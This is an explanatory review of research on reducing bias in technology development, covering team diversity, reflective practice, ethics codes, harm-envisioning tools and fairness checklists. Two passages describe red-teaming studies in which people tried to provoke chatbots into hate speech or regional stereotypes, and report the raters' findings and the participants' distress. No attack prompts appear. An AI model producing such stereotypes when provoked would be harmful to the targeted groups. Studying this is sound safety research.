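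- Members of an affected group notice problems that others miss.
- Different people make different errors, which partly cancel out when a team combines their work.
- Diverse teams perform better in general.

Any of these could be true without the others, and they don't all require the same kind of diversity. De Souza Santos and colleagues explain that researchers who study software teams distinguish social diversity (such as gender, age and ethnicity) from informational diversity (training and experience) and value diversity (beliefs and goals). If a team relies on personal experience to notice a problem, it needs a member of the group concerned. Any two people's errors can cancel if they make different mistakes, whether because of their sex, their training or the method they chose.

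### Noticing what others miss

For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran three experiments with 769 members of the public. They showed participants the photographs used to train a prototype program that reads emotions from faces. In one set, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so the program could learn to treat race as a sign of mood. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed nothing wrong.

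The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to see the problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Being Black seemed to help people notice a slight against their own group, but not unbalanced data in general, so a team would need members from every group that its product might fail.

Participants more often suspected bias once they saw the program classify white faces correctly and Black faces wrongly. This suggests that a team could catch the same fault more easily by measuring error rates separately for each group, as *Gender Shades* did. These measurements can reveal a gap whether or not anyone on the team belongs to the group concerned, but someone still has to decide which groups to measure.

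In *STAR* (2024), people tried to provoke a language model into hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, and others judged whether it had broken its rules. Raters from the targeted group found a violation in 50 percent of the hate speech conversations, and other raters in 41 percent. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the overall gap is uncertain because the paper gives the other raters' combined rate for both categories as 30 percent in the text and 39 percent in a table.

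Raters from the targeted group more often flagged indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while other raters more often objected when the model let a user's offensive remark pass. The other raters also seemed readier to excuse a conversation because the model had added a disclaimer.

These ratings have no independent right answer, so a higher rate among insiders could mean that they detect more or that they set a lower threshold. The distinction matters less for insults than for medical errors, because whether a remark is insulting depends largely on how the people it targets take it. A more practical weakness is that insiders and outsiders mostly rated different conversations, and only 17 percent had raters from both groups.

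#### Interviews with four AI teams

To find out whether this happens in working teams, de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 25 people at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. They worked on four projects: a sign language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and facial recognition for a cosmetics company. According to the interviewees, diversity plays six roles:

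1. Team members with different backgrounds spot more kinds of bias.
2. They develop empathy for users unlike themselves.
3. They recognise systemic discrimination that others would dismiss as a rare exception.
4. They consider more groups when they make decisions.
5. They combine different expertise to solve complicated cases.
6. They question one another's assumptions throughout a project, which acts as a safeguard.

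The most convincing accounts describe specific events. One interviewee said that working with a deaf person "completely changed the way we worked", and another said that a deaf colleague led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product. A third described revising a set of photographs to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models did not represent them.

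Many of the other remarks are predictions rather than reports of what happened. For example, one interviewee said that an all-white team might have nobody sensitive enough to notice racial bias, which is plausible. The researchers did not compare these teams with less diverse ones or measure bias in the finished products. Twenty of the 25 interviewees were white and one was Black, so few could speak from experience about racism.

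The interviewees also had reasons to give positive answers. They were not anonymous to the researchers, some had joined because colleagues suggested them, and they knew that the subject was bias. None described conflict, although other studies of diverse software teams have found it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given answers they thought acceptable. The interviews are good evidence of how a colleague's experience can reveal a fault, but not of how often it does.

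### How different errors cancel out

Suppose that two programmers each build a model to predict people's scores on a mathematics test, and their employer averages the two predictions. Where one model guesses too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel. Let V be the variance of each model's errors, a measure of how widely they scatter, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors. Adding the errors together gives a variance of V + V + 2rV. Halving the sum to get the average divides the variance by four, so

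variance of the averaged prediction = V(1 + r) / 2

If two programmers' errors each have variance V and the correlation between them is r, the average of their errors has variance V(1 + r) / 2. If r is 1, both programmers make the same mistakes and averaging does not reduce the variance. If r is 0.8, the variance falls to 0.9V, and if r is 0.2, it falls to 0.6V. For n programmers, the variance of the average is V(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

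| Correlation between errors (r) | Two programmers | Ten programmers | Very many programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90V | 0.82V | 0.80V |
| 0.2 | 0.60V | 0.28V | 0.20V |
| 0 | 0.50V | 0.10V | Close to 0 |

Two programmers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 together predict more accurately than any number of programmers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. An employer who wants accurate predictions may therefore gain more by adding one person who thinks differently from the team than by adding a dozen who think like it.

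However, averaging two programmers' models cancels their biases only when those biases run in opposite directions. If both models underestimate women's scores by 10 points, so does the average. If one underestimates them by 10 points and the other by 4, the average is 7 points too low, which is worse than using the better model alone.

A firm could easily miss this. Suppose V is 400, so a typical error is about 20 points. The usual measure of total error is the variance plus the square of the bias. For women, each model's total error is therefore 400 + 100 = 500. Averaging two models with an r of 0.2 cuts the total to 240 + 100 = 340. The predictions are more accurate overall, but women's scores are still 10 points too low on average.

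The calculation also assumes that people work separately and then combine their results. If a team discusses a problem and writes one program together, the most senior member's errors may prevail.

### An experiment with about 400 programmers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested whether biased software comes mainly from biased programmers or from biased data. They had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical facts found in a job application. About 80 percent of the engineers did the task as graded homework for a university course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then ran each program on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

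The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Some received data that represented the population. Others received a sample of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, which made the data biased against women. *Biased Programmers?*, the experiment's registered plan (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), calls this sample a "dataset of convenience".

| Training data | Help given | Result |
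|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours spent on the task |
| Skewed | A reminder that the data might be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from lower variance, not lower bias |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most didn't follow it and did worse than those who got only the reminder |

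The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. Students, for example, faced one of two pass marks and could earn one of two levels of extra credit. Engineers with representative data responded more to these incentives and worked harder, which accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The researchers tested directly for discrimination by having the programs assess pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for gender.

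Biased data caused most of the bias, though its share would have been smaller if the researchers had chosen a less skewed sample. The result still fits the earlier cases, in which bias entered software through its data and there was no clear evidence that a developer held a stereotype.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers whose scores on the Implicit Association Test showed little bias about gender and careers. These results cast serious doubt on the idea that hiring less prejudiced programmers, or programmers from groups that suffer discrimination, will by itself make software fairer. The evidence is weaker for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5 percent of the sample, or roughly 20 people, than for women, who made up 29 percent.

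Two male programmers' errors were more likely to be correlated than those of a man and a woman, so averaging a mixed pair's predictions gave more accurate results than averaging two men's. VentureBeat misread the findings and had to correct its headline and article. According to the corrected version, individuals were about equally biased, whatever their race or gender, but men were more likely to make the same errors as each other.

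The researchers describe the mixed pair's errors as uncorrelated. If that were exactly true, r would be 0 and averaging would halve the variance, but their four-page summary gives no figure for r or for the gain in accuracy. Greater accuracy also wouldn't necessarily mean greater fairness, because everyone in three of the four groups learned from a sample skewed in the same way, and averaging can't remove an error that all the programs share.

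The experiment is a better test of whether a diverse team's errors cancel out than of whether its members notice problems. The researchers had already decided what to predict and which data to use, so no engineer could object to either choice. In the hospital software described earlier, the harm came from predicting cost instead of illness. A team member who knew patients with poor access to care might have questioned that decision, but a programmer who joined after it was made could only have made the cost predictions more accurate.

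### Whether diverse teams perform better in general

Consultants and business writers often say that diverse teams make better decisions, and some cite a figure of 87 percent. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* traces the figure to a study by the firm Cloverpop, which compared diverse teams with individuals deciding alone. The figure doesn't show that diverse teams do better than uniform ones, because any reasonably good team might beat an individual.

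Diversity could help a team, because members who know different things have more ideas to draw on and fewer shared blind spots. It could also divide the team, because people tend to favour their own group. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, including many in Chinese and other languages that earlier reviews had left out. The table gives the average correlation between each type of diversity and performance.

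| Type of diversity | Examples | Average correlation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, nationality, ethnicity | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Job-related | Function, length of service | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 |
| All types | | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 |

These correlations are positive but tiny. With a correlation of 0.024, about 51 of every 100 teams in the more diverse half would perform above the median, compared with 49 in the less diverse half. Diversity of gender, nationality, degree subject, job function and length of service each had a small but reliable link with performance, while diversity of age, race or ethnicity, educational level and values did not. Race and ethnicity, which matter most in many cases of biased software, accounted for only 9 percent of the results on demographic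 diversity.

Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.17 and 0.22 in 80 percent of cases, so diversity may help some teams and harm others. The link was stronger for research and development teams (0.058) than for other teams (0.020), mainly because of job-related diversity. It was also stronger for creative work, but again not for demographic diversity. For a company that designs new products, these results are a better argument for mixing engineers, designers and doctors than for mixing men and women or people of different ethnic backgrounds.

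Even the demographic correlation of 0.014 may be too high. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the expected statistically significant negative results for demographic diversity were published. When they left out 23 papers with signs of reporting errors, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all of this research is also observational, so the correlation may arise because successful firms find it easier to attract a varied staff.

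Most studies also assume that equal increases in measured diversity have equal effects. The most common measure, the Blau index, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each category. For a team of men and women, the index rises from 0 to 0.18 as the share of women goes from zero to 10 percent, but only from 0.48 to 0.50 as it goes from 40 to 50 percent. On this measure, the first woman on a team of ten is nine times as large a change as the fifth. That weighting may suit noticing problems, since one deaf colleague was apparently enough to change how a team worked, but it may not suit speaking up, which can be harder for someone who is alone. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested whether the effect of diversity follows a curve, and only one of those properly tested whether the effect changes direction.

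These results are hard to apply here mainly because they measure team performance, not bias in the technology teams build. About 43 percent of them concern top management teams, often with company profits as the measure. A team can work quickly and make money from a product that fails a minority of its users. A correlation between diversity and performance, whether weak or strong, therefore doesn't show whether diverse teams build fairer technology.

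### Conflict, burden and lack of power

Diverse teams can also have drawbacks. A 2021 review by Triana and colleagues, summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, found that teams whose members differed more in personality, values and culture had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14), though they performed no worse. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, in which people sort their teammates into "us" and "them". Members of a team made diverse to reduce bias can therefore still judge each other by group.

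In research that de Souza Santos and colleagues review, programmers working in racially mixed pairs sometimes felt anxious even when the work went well. Multicultural teams had misunderstandings mainly early on, before they had settled on common ways of working. Some friction may be useful. Wallrich and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who can't assume their colleagues think as they do have to spell out their assumptions, which lets others question them.

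A heavier burden may fall on the people whose experience the team wants to use. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 current or former students of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans stereotype as less able. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that stereotype and answered questionnaires before and after.

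Their distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, measured against how much the change varied between people. They became more conscious of the stigma (0.7) and thought less well of their group (0.5), but their opinion of themselves didn't reliably change. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of strong reactions, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

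They also valued the work. Many felt they were protecting others like them, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. The study had no comparison group of people outside the stereotyped group, who might also have found the task upsetting, and it measured feelings only on the day. The researchers excluded applicants with signs of trauma, offered a rest and a meditation exercise afterwards, and paid everyone. An employee who becomes the team's unofficial expert on racism may get none of these protections and may have to do the work for years.

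Someone who notices a problem must also be able to get it fixed. In the opinion article *Empower Diversity in AI Development*, Werder, Cao and colleagues argue that the lack of diversity among developers is itself a source of bias, and that a team's make-up should mirror that of the people its product affects. They also warn that "diversity washing", in which a company makes a show of diversity without changing how it works, may do more harm than good. One of the Brazilian and Portuguese interviewees similarly said that ethics reviews risk becoming superficial without real diversity.

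Few studies record how a team divides authority, so research on teams supports the importance of power only indirectly. Wallrich and colleagues instead used a measure of how far people in each country accept inequalities of power. Diversity was more positively linked to performance in countries where people accept such inequalities less. This fits the idea that junior members need to be able to contradict senior ones, but other differences between countries could also explain it.

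### Asking people outside the team

A small team cannot include someone from every group its product affects. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, a randomly chosen team of ten has an 18 percent chance of including at least one member of it. Teams can instead pay outsiders to test a product or comment on its design. Kim and colleagues cite a project in which medical professionals tested healthcare software and found clinical risks that the technical staff had missed.

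An outside panel can include the groups most likely to suffer from a fault, and its members don't depend on the team leader for promotion, but it can be hard to assemble. The *STAR* researchers tried to match raters with the groups under discussion but couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. Outside testers can also suffer the distress that Kim and colleagues measured.

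Outsiders can achieve less when the team consults them late. Testers who see a finished product can report that it insults them or fails to recognise their faces, but by then the team has already chosen what the system predicts and collected its data. Developers can raise doubts while those choices are still open, and so can outsiders if the team consults them early enough. One person interviewed by de Souza Santos and colleagues said that decisions on their project became more robust when underrepresented groups gave feedback and specialists took part in development as well as testing.

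## Whether reflective practice reduces bias in technology development

In reflective practice, practitioners deliberately and repeatedly examine their own assumptions and decisions. A technology development team can use it to question its choices before any outsider does. The idea owes most to the philosopher Donald Schön, whose 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner* examined how architects, engineers, psychotherapists and other professionals work. Schön argued that much of their skill lies in deciding what the problem is, and he rejected the view that they mainly apply scientific knowledge to clear problems. In his account, professionals notice when a situation surprises them and rethink their approach, either while they work or afterwards.

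The hospital software described earlier shows why this matters for bias. Its developers predicted cost accurately, and their mistake was to choose cost as the thing to predict. A team that wanted to apply Schön's idea would do four things:

- name its assumptions, such as the belief that cost reflects need
- ask whom the design leaves out or serves badly
- write down the reasons for each main decision at the time
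- return to those reasons after release and compare them with what happened

### A session on a hiring tool

Suppose a company wants software to rank applicants for call-centre jobs. The team has a prototype, trained on past employees' records, that predicts who will stay for two years. Before developing it further, five members meet for 90 minutes, and one of them writes down what the group decides.

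They start with what the prototype predicts. A designer points out that some employees left because the company changed their shifts, which is hardest on people who care for children or parents. The records count these employees as bad hires, so the software would learn to mark down applicants who resemble them. An engineer adds that the records cover only people the company hired, so they contain nothing about the kinds of applicant it has always turned down.

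The group then asks who loses out. The prototype has ranked 400 applicants, and the company would interview the top 160.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40% |
| Women | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40% |
| Both sexes | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Men and women can have the same chance of an interview, and so can younger and older applicants, while older women have a 30 percent chance and older men a 50 percent chance. The ratio is 0.6, which fails the four-fifths test because it is below 0.8. Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* includes a warning about this problem, because looking at one group at a time can hide harm to people who belong to more than one.

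By the end of the meeting, the record has three entries.

| Assumption | Decision | Reason | What would count against the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stay two years were good hires | Predict the share of customers' problems that each person solves | Staff control this more than they control their shifts | The share depends mostly on which shifts people work |
| Past hires resemble future applicants | Interview a random 5 percent of low-ranked applicants | The company will otherwise never see how they do | None of them turns out to suit the job |
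| Equal rates for men and women show that the ranking is fair | Compare combinations of sex and age | The prototype puts older women at a disadvantage | Gaps appear in combinations the team did not check |

Six months after release, the team rereads the record. If the low-ranked applicants who were hired have done as well as everyone else, the ranking isn't working. Because the team wrote down why it ran the test, it may find that result harder to explain away.

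### Considering the opposite

Reflective practice can reduce bias only if it changes how people judge. It includes looking for reasons a decision might be wrong, which psychologists call considering the opposite. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 with students who felt strongly for or against the death penalty. The students read research on whether executions deter murder. People usually find more faults in a study that contradicts their views, and telling the students to be objective and unbiased did not change this. The bias weakened when the researchers asked the students whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

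A development team could ask itself a similar question. If a test showed its product to be fair, the team could ask whether it would trust the same test had it shown the product to be unfair. This is more useful than an instruction to be fair because it gives people something specific to do. In their review of debiasing, Axt and To describe several reasons why such a question might work. People may settle on a view between the two conclusions, become less certain, or find the other outcome easier to imagine. In one experiment, considering an alternative helped only when people found the alternative believable.

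Considering the opposite can also give one person part of the benefit of a second opinion. In a study that Axt and To cite, people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano. Their estimates were more accurate when they averaged their own guess with one they made by imagining the view of someone who disagreed with them. Imagining someone who agreed helped less. This fits the arithmetic in the previous section, where averaging helps most when errors differ.

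In a 2024 review, Axt and To found no close use of the "consider the opposite" method in research on prejudice or discrimination. They were hopeful because it had reduced other errors among managers and police officers, but they also noted growing evidence that attempts to change how people think about groups have little lasting effect. Later tests with developers, described below, ask people to imagine how a product could do harm, which is related but doesn't involve arguing against a decision about a particular person. The evidence for the method as a remedy for discrimination therefore still comes from its success with other biases.

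### Having to explain a decision

Someone may also later ask the team to justify its record. In one experiment that Axt and To describe, groups chose an employee for a home for adolescents who had been convicted of crimes. They had 16 facts about each applicant, ranging from years of experience in social work to whether the person smoked. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining how they had reached their decision considered more of the facts and applied them more consistently across applicants.

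Accountability has also reduced bias between groups in hypothetical decisions. Students who expected to justify themselves showed less bias against Hispanic people when they judged whether a student was guilty of assault. In a more recent mock hiring task, accountability improved evaluations of gay applicants compared with straight ones.

Paying people for accuracy did not reduce bias, although it is also meant to increase motivation. Axt and To suggest that accountability works better because having to explain a decision leads people to adopt a more careful method, but they say researchers still need to test this.

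Accountability can also make judgement worse. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that it works best when people learn, before making a decision, that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, and if they have already made the decision, they tend to defend it. On this evidence, a manager who plainly wants to launch the product is a poor audience for a team's reasons, and a review held after the launch comes too late to improve the decision.

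### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

Professional bodies publish codes of ethics partly to prompt this kind of thinking. The best-known in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it.

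Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, such as whether to copy source code onto a personal drive to finish work at home, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any answer, among students or professionals. Because the comparison group had also read about ethical standards, the experiment tested what the code adds to a general statement of good intentions. The dilemmas dealt with matters such as privacy and honesty to customers, so the result applies only indirectly to bias between groups.

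One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less when it detected an emissions test. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would build such software, and the proportions were similar with and without the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have built the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from the consequences of a real case than from a list of principles. But the study didn't assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

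### Whether tools help developers notice harm

Other research measured an earlier step, whether developers notice a problem at all. A datasheet is a short document that accompanies a dataset and describes how people collected the data, whom it covers, whether they consented and what it is suitable for. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave engineers an unfamiliar face recognition dataset, gave some of them a datasheet for it, and asked them all to think aloud as they worked. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to understand the issues.

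A datasheet helps the people who read it, but its writer has to know what to include. Several newer tools instead prompt developers to imagine harms. *Farsight* (2024) describes one that appears beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of similar products that went wrong and a language model's suggestions about who might use the product and how it might hurt them.

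The researchers tested the tool on 42 Google employees. Each person listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help, used one of three aids on a different product, and then listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, people named 2.4 more harms in the final list than in the first after using the full tool, 3.0 more after using a simpler version, and 0.1 fewer after using a written guide that combined existing advice. Many participants at first thought about technical failures, and later thought more about who would use the product and for what.

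The harms they named were no more likely or severe than before, according to seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper. This finding is weak because the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Even experienced reviewers may not be able to tell which harms on a long list deserve a team's attention.

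#### Reaching people who don't care

People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI (RAI) probably care about it already. To reach others, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out people with a strong interest in fairness. Each of the 29 practitioners looked for possible harms in one of their own projects, using a section of Microsoft's assessment template. They did one task without help, and for the next they read two stories that a language model had written about their project.

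Some participants got plain stories, while others got ones designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and delays its repairs, until the lift breaks down with the only disabled employee inside.

| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
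| Minutes on the second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed on the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm on the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People who read vivid stories took twice as long over the second task and found more than four times as many new kinds of harm. One man who built tools for writing code had dismissed the subject as irrelevant to his field, but after reading the stories he accepted that his tool might work less well on projects not written in English. The number of new kinds of harm is better evidence than the extra time, which people may have spent reading more or puzzling over a strange story.

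Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described specific steps, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read plain stories mostly described vague plans or no change. This is only weak evidence that the stories affected decisions, because few people replied and the researchers did not verify what they said they had done.

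Research from 2026 also focuses on awareness. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes groups who discussed the ethics of technology designs with role-playing AI agents. Participants' scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning. The researchers compared the same people before and after, so part of the gain may come from learning what kinds of answers scored well. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) describes cards that pair a value with a possible harm. The researchers surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12. The designers found the cards clear and useful, but the researchers did not measure what they went on to build.

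### Whether the finished product is fairer

A developer who notices a harm must still decide that it matters, find a remedy, get permission to use it and make it work. None of these studies of codes, datasheets and stories measured whether the resulting product treated groups more equally. In the experiment with about 400 programmers, which did measure this, a simple reminder that the data might be biased improved accuracy mainly by reducing random error rather than bias.

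That reminder was much less than a full session like those described above, and the programmers could not change what their programs predicted. The hospital software shows how much it can help to reconsider what a program predicts. But outside researchers with detailed medical records found the software's fault, and the developers might not have found it just by discussing their assumptions.

Researchers could test this directly by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could randomly assign engineers to a reflective session or an equal amount of ordinary planning, let them choose the data and the target, and run their programs on people whose outcomes are known. Such a trial would be expensive with real products, which take months and depend on many people, but a shorter one with several small teams is feasible.

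### When reflection becomes paperwork

Nahar and colleagues also spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to adopt responsible AI practices. A governance team had written templates, step-by-step instructions and training modules, but many data scientists ignored them. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. One team completed its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. The observations come from a single organisation, but they show how a team can complete its templates without reflecting.

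Checklists in other fields have failed in similar ways. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how airline pilots in the 1980s skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together, and so missed essential steps. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

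Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, through 14 interviews and 27 workshops. Its items follow the stages of a project, from the first idea to changes after release, and prompt teams to examine their plans for possible harms. Teams define their own criteria for fairness, because several participants feared that a fixed target would be easy to game. The checklist is meant to start a discussion, and Madaio and colleagues compare it with checklists in structural engineering, which ensure that the right people have met and talked about risks that nobody can list in advance.

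The study shows what practitioners want from a checklist, but it did not test whether teams that use one build fairer products. Teams also need to adapt general checklists to each product, the subject of a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*.

The participants' other main worries were time and authority. One said, "I get paid to go fast", and explained that competitors released new versions every week. Another said that a person who raised concerns had to be an "annoying squeaky wheel", because the process had no set point for raising them. Some feared for their careers. Many thought that a formal checklist could help, since an employee who raises a problem because the list requires it is less likely to seem a troublemaker, but that it would work only if senior managers supported it. One participant described the effect as "magic" when a chief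 technology officer told staff to think about ethics.

Volkswagen's engineers lacked such authority, and more reflection would not have given it to them. According to McNamara and colleagues, they saw the problem and objected to managers but did not go to the authorities, and the cars went on sale.

### Blind spots and convenient reasons

Reflection also requires people to see their own biases, and they are poor at this. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people consider themselves less prone to various biases than the average person. Many stood by this self-assessment even after reading how such a bias could have affected it. Training in careful thought may not help much. Axt and To cite a study in which the order of moral cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments as much as other people's.

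Confidence in one's own objectivity can increase bias. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, who ran the police chief experiment described earlier, reported in 2007 that people led to see themselves as objective were more likely to favour a man over an otherwise identical woman, if they held stereotypes or had just been exposed to them. People who feel objective seem to trust whatever comes to mind. A reflection session that leaves a team confident in its own fairness could therefore make the team more biased.

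People can also use reflection to justify what they already want, as the students choosing a police chief seem to have done. A development team might consider several reasonable definitions of fairness and choose the one its product already meets. Choosing the definition before seeing the results would guard against this.

These problems are also a reason for teams to ask questions they can answer with data. Asking "Are we biased against older women?" invites reassurance, whereas asking how many older women the prototype would interview produces a number that anyone on the team can check. Discussion may be more useful when it concerns biases in general. Axt and To describe an experiment in which Hungarian students discussed what several errors of judgement have in common. The students then did better on tests of errors they had not discussed, and better than students who had only reviewed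 a list of biases. The experiment did not cover discrimination.

### Arguments that lead managers back to human review

Teams seldom have the final say on whether a company uses their product, and managers can also draw the wrong lesson from thinking about bias. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about fairness in AI. Managers who read arguments stressing that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to abandon the AI system and have people review cases by hand, and they expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. The effect persisted even when the system reduced gender and racial disparities, and when engineers could feasibly have improved it.

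Suppose a company's recruiters interview 20 percent of Black applicants and 30 percent of white applicants, and software would raise the first figure to 27 percent and leave the second unchanged. The software would still be biased by this measure, but a manager who rejected it for that reason would keep a process in which Black applicants are two thirds as likely as white applicants to get an interview, instead of nine tenths as likely.

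Arguments that compared AI with existing practice instead made managers more willing to use it. This comparison is more informative, but it can also mislead, because a manager who is satisfied that AI beats a poor process may never pay for the improvement that would close the remaining gap. The researchers also varied whether the arguments had what they call a "scientific veneer". The veneer changed what managers did, but it did not particularly help either critics or supporters of AI.

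The team in the call-centre example found that its prototype would interview 30 percent of older women but, like the managers who rejected the system, didn't ask what share the company's recruiters had been interviewing before. Without that figure, the team can't tell whether the software would improve older women's chances or reduce them.
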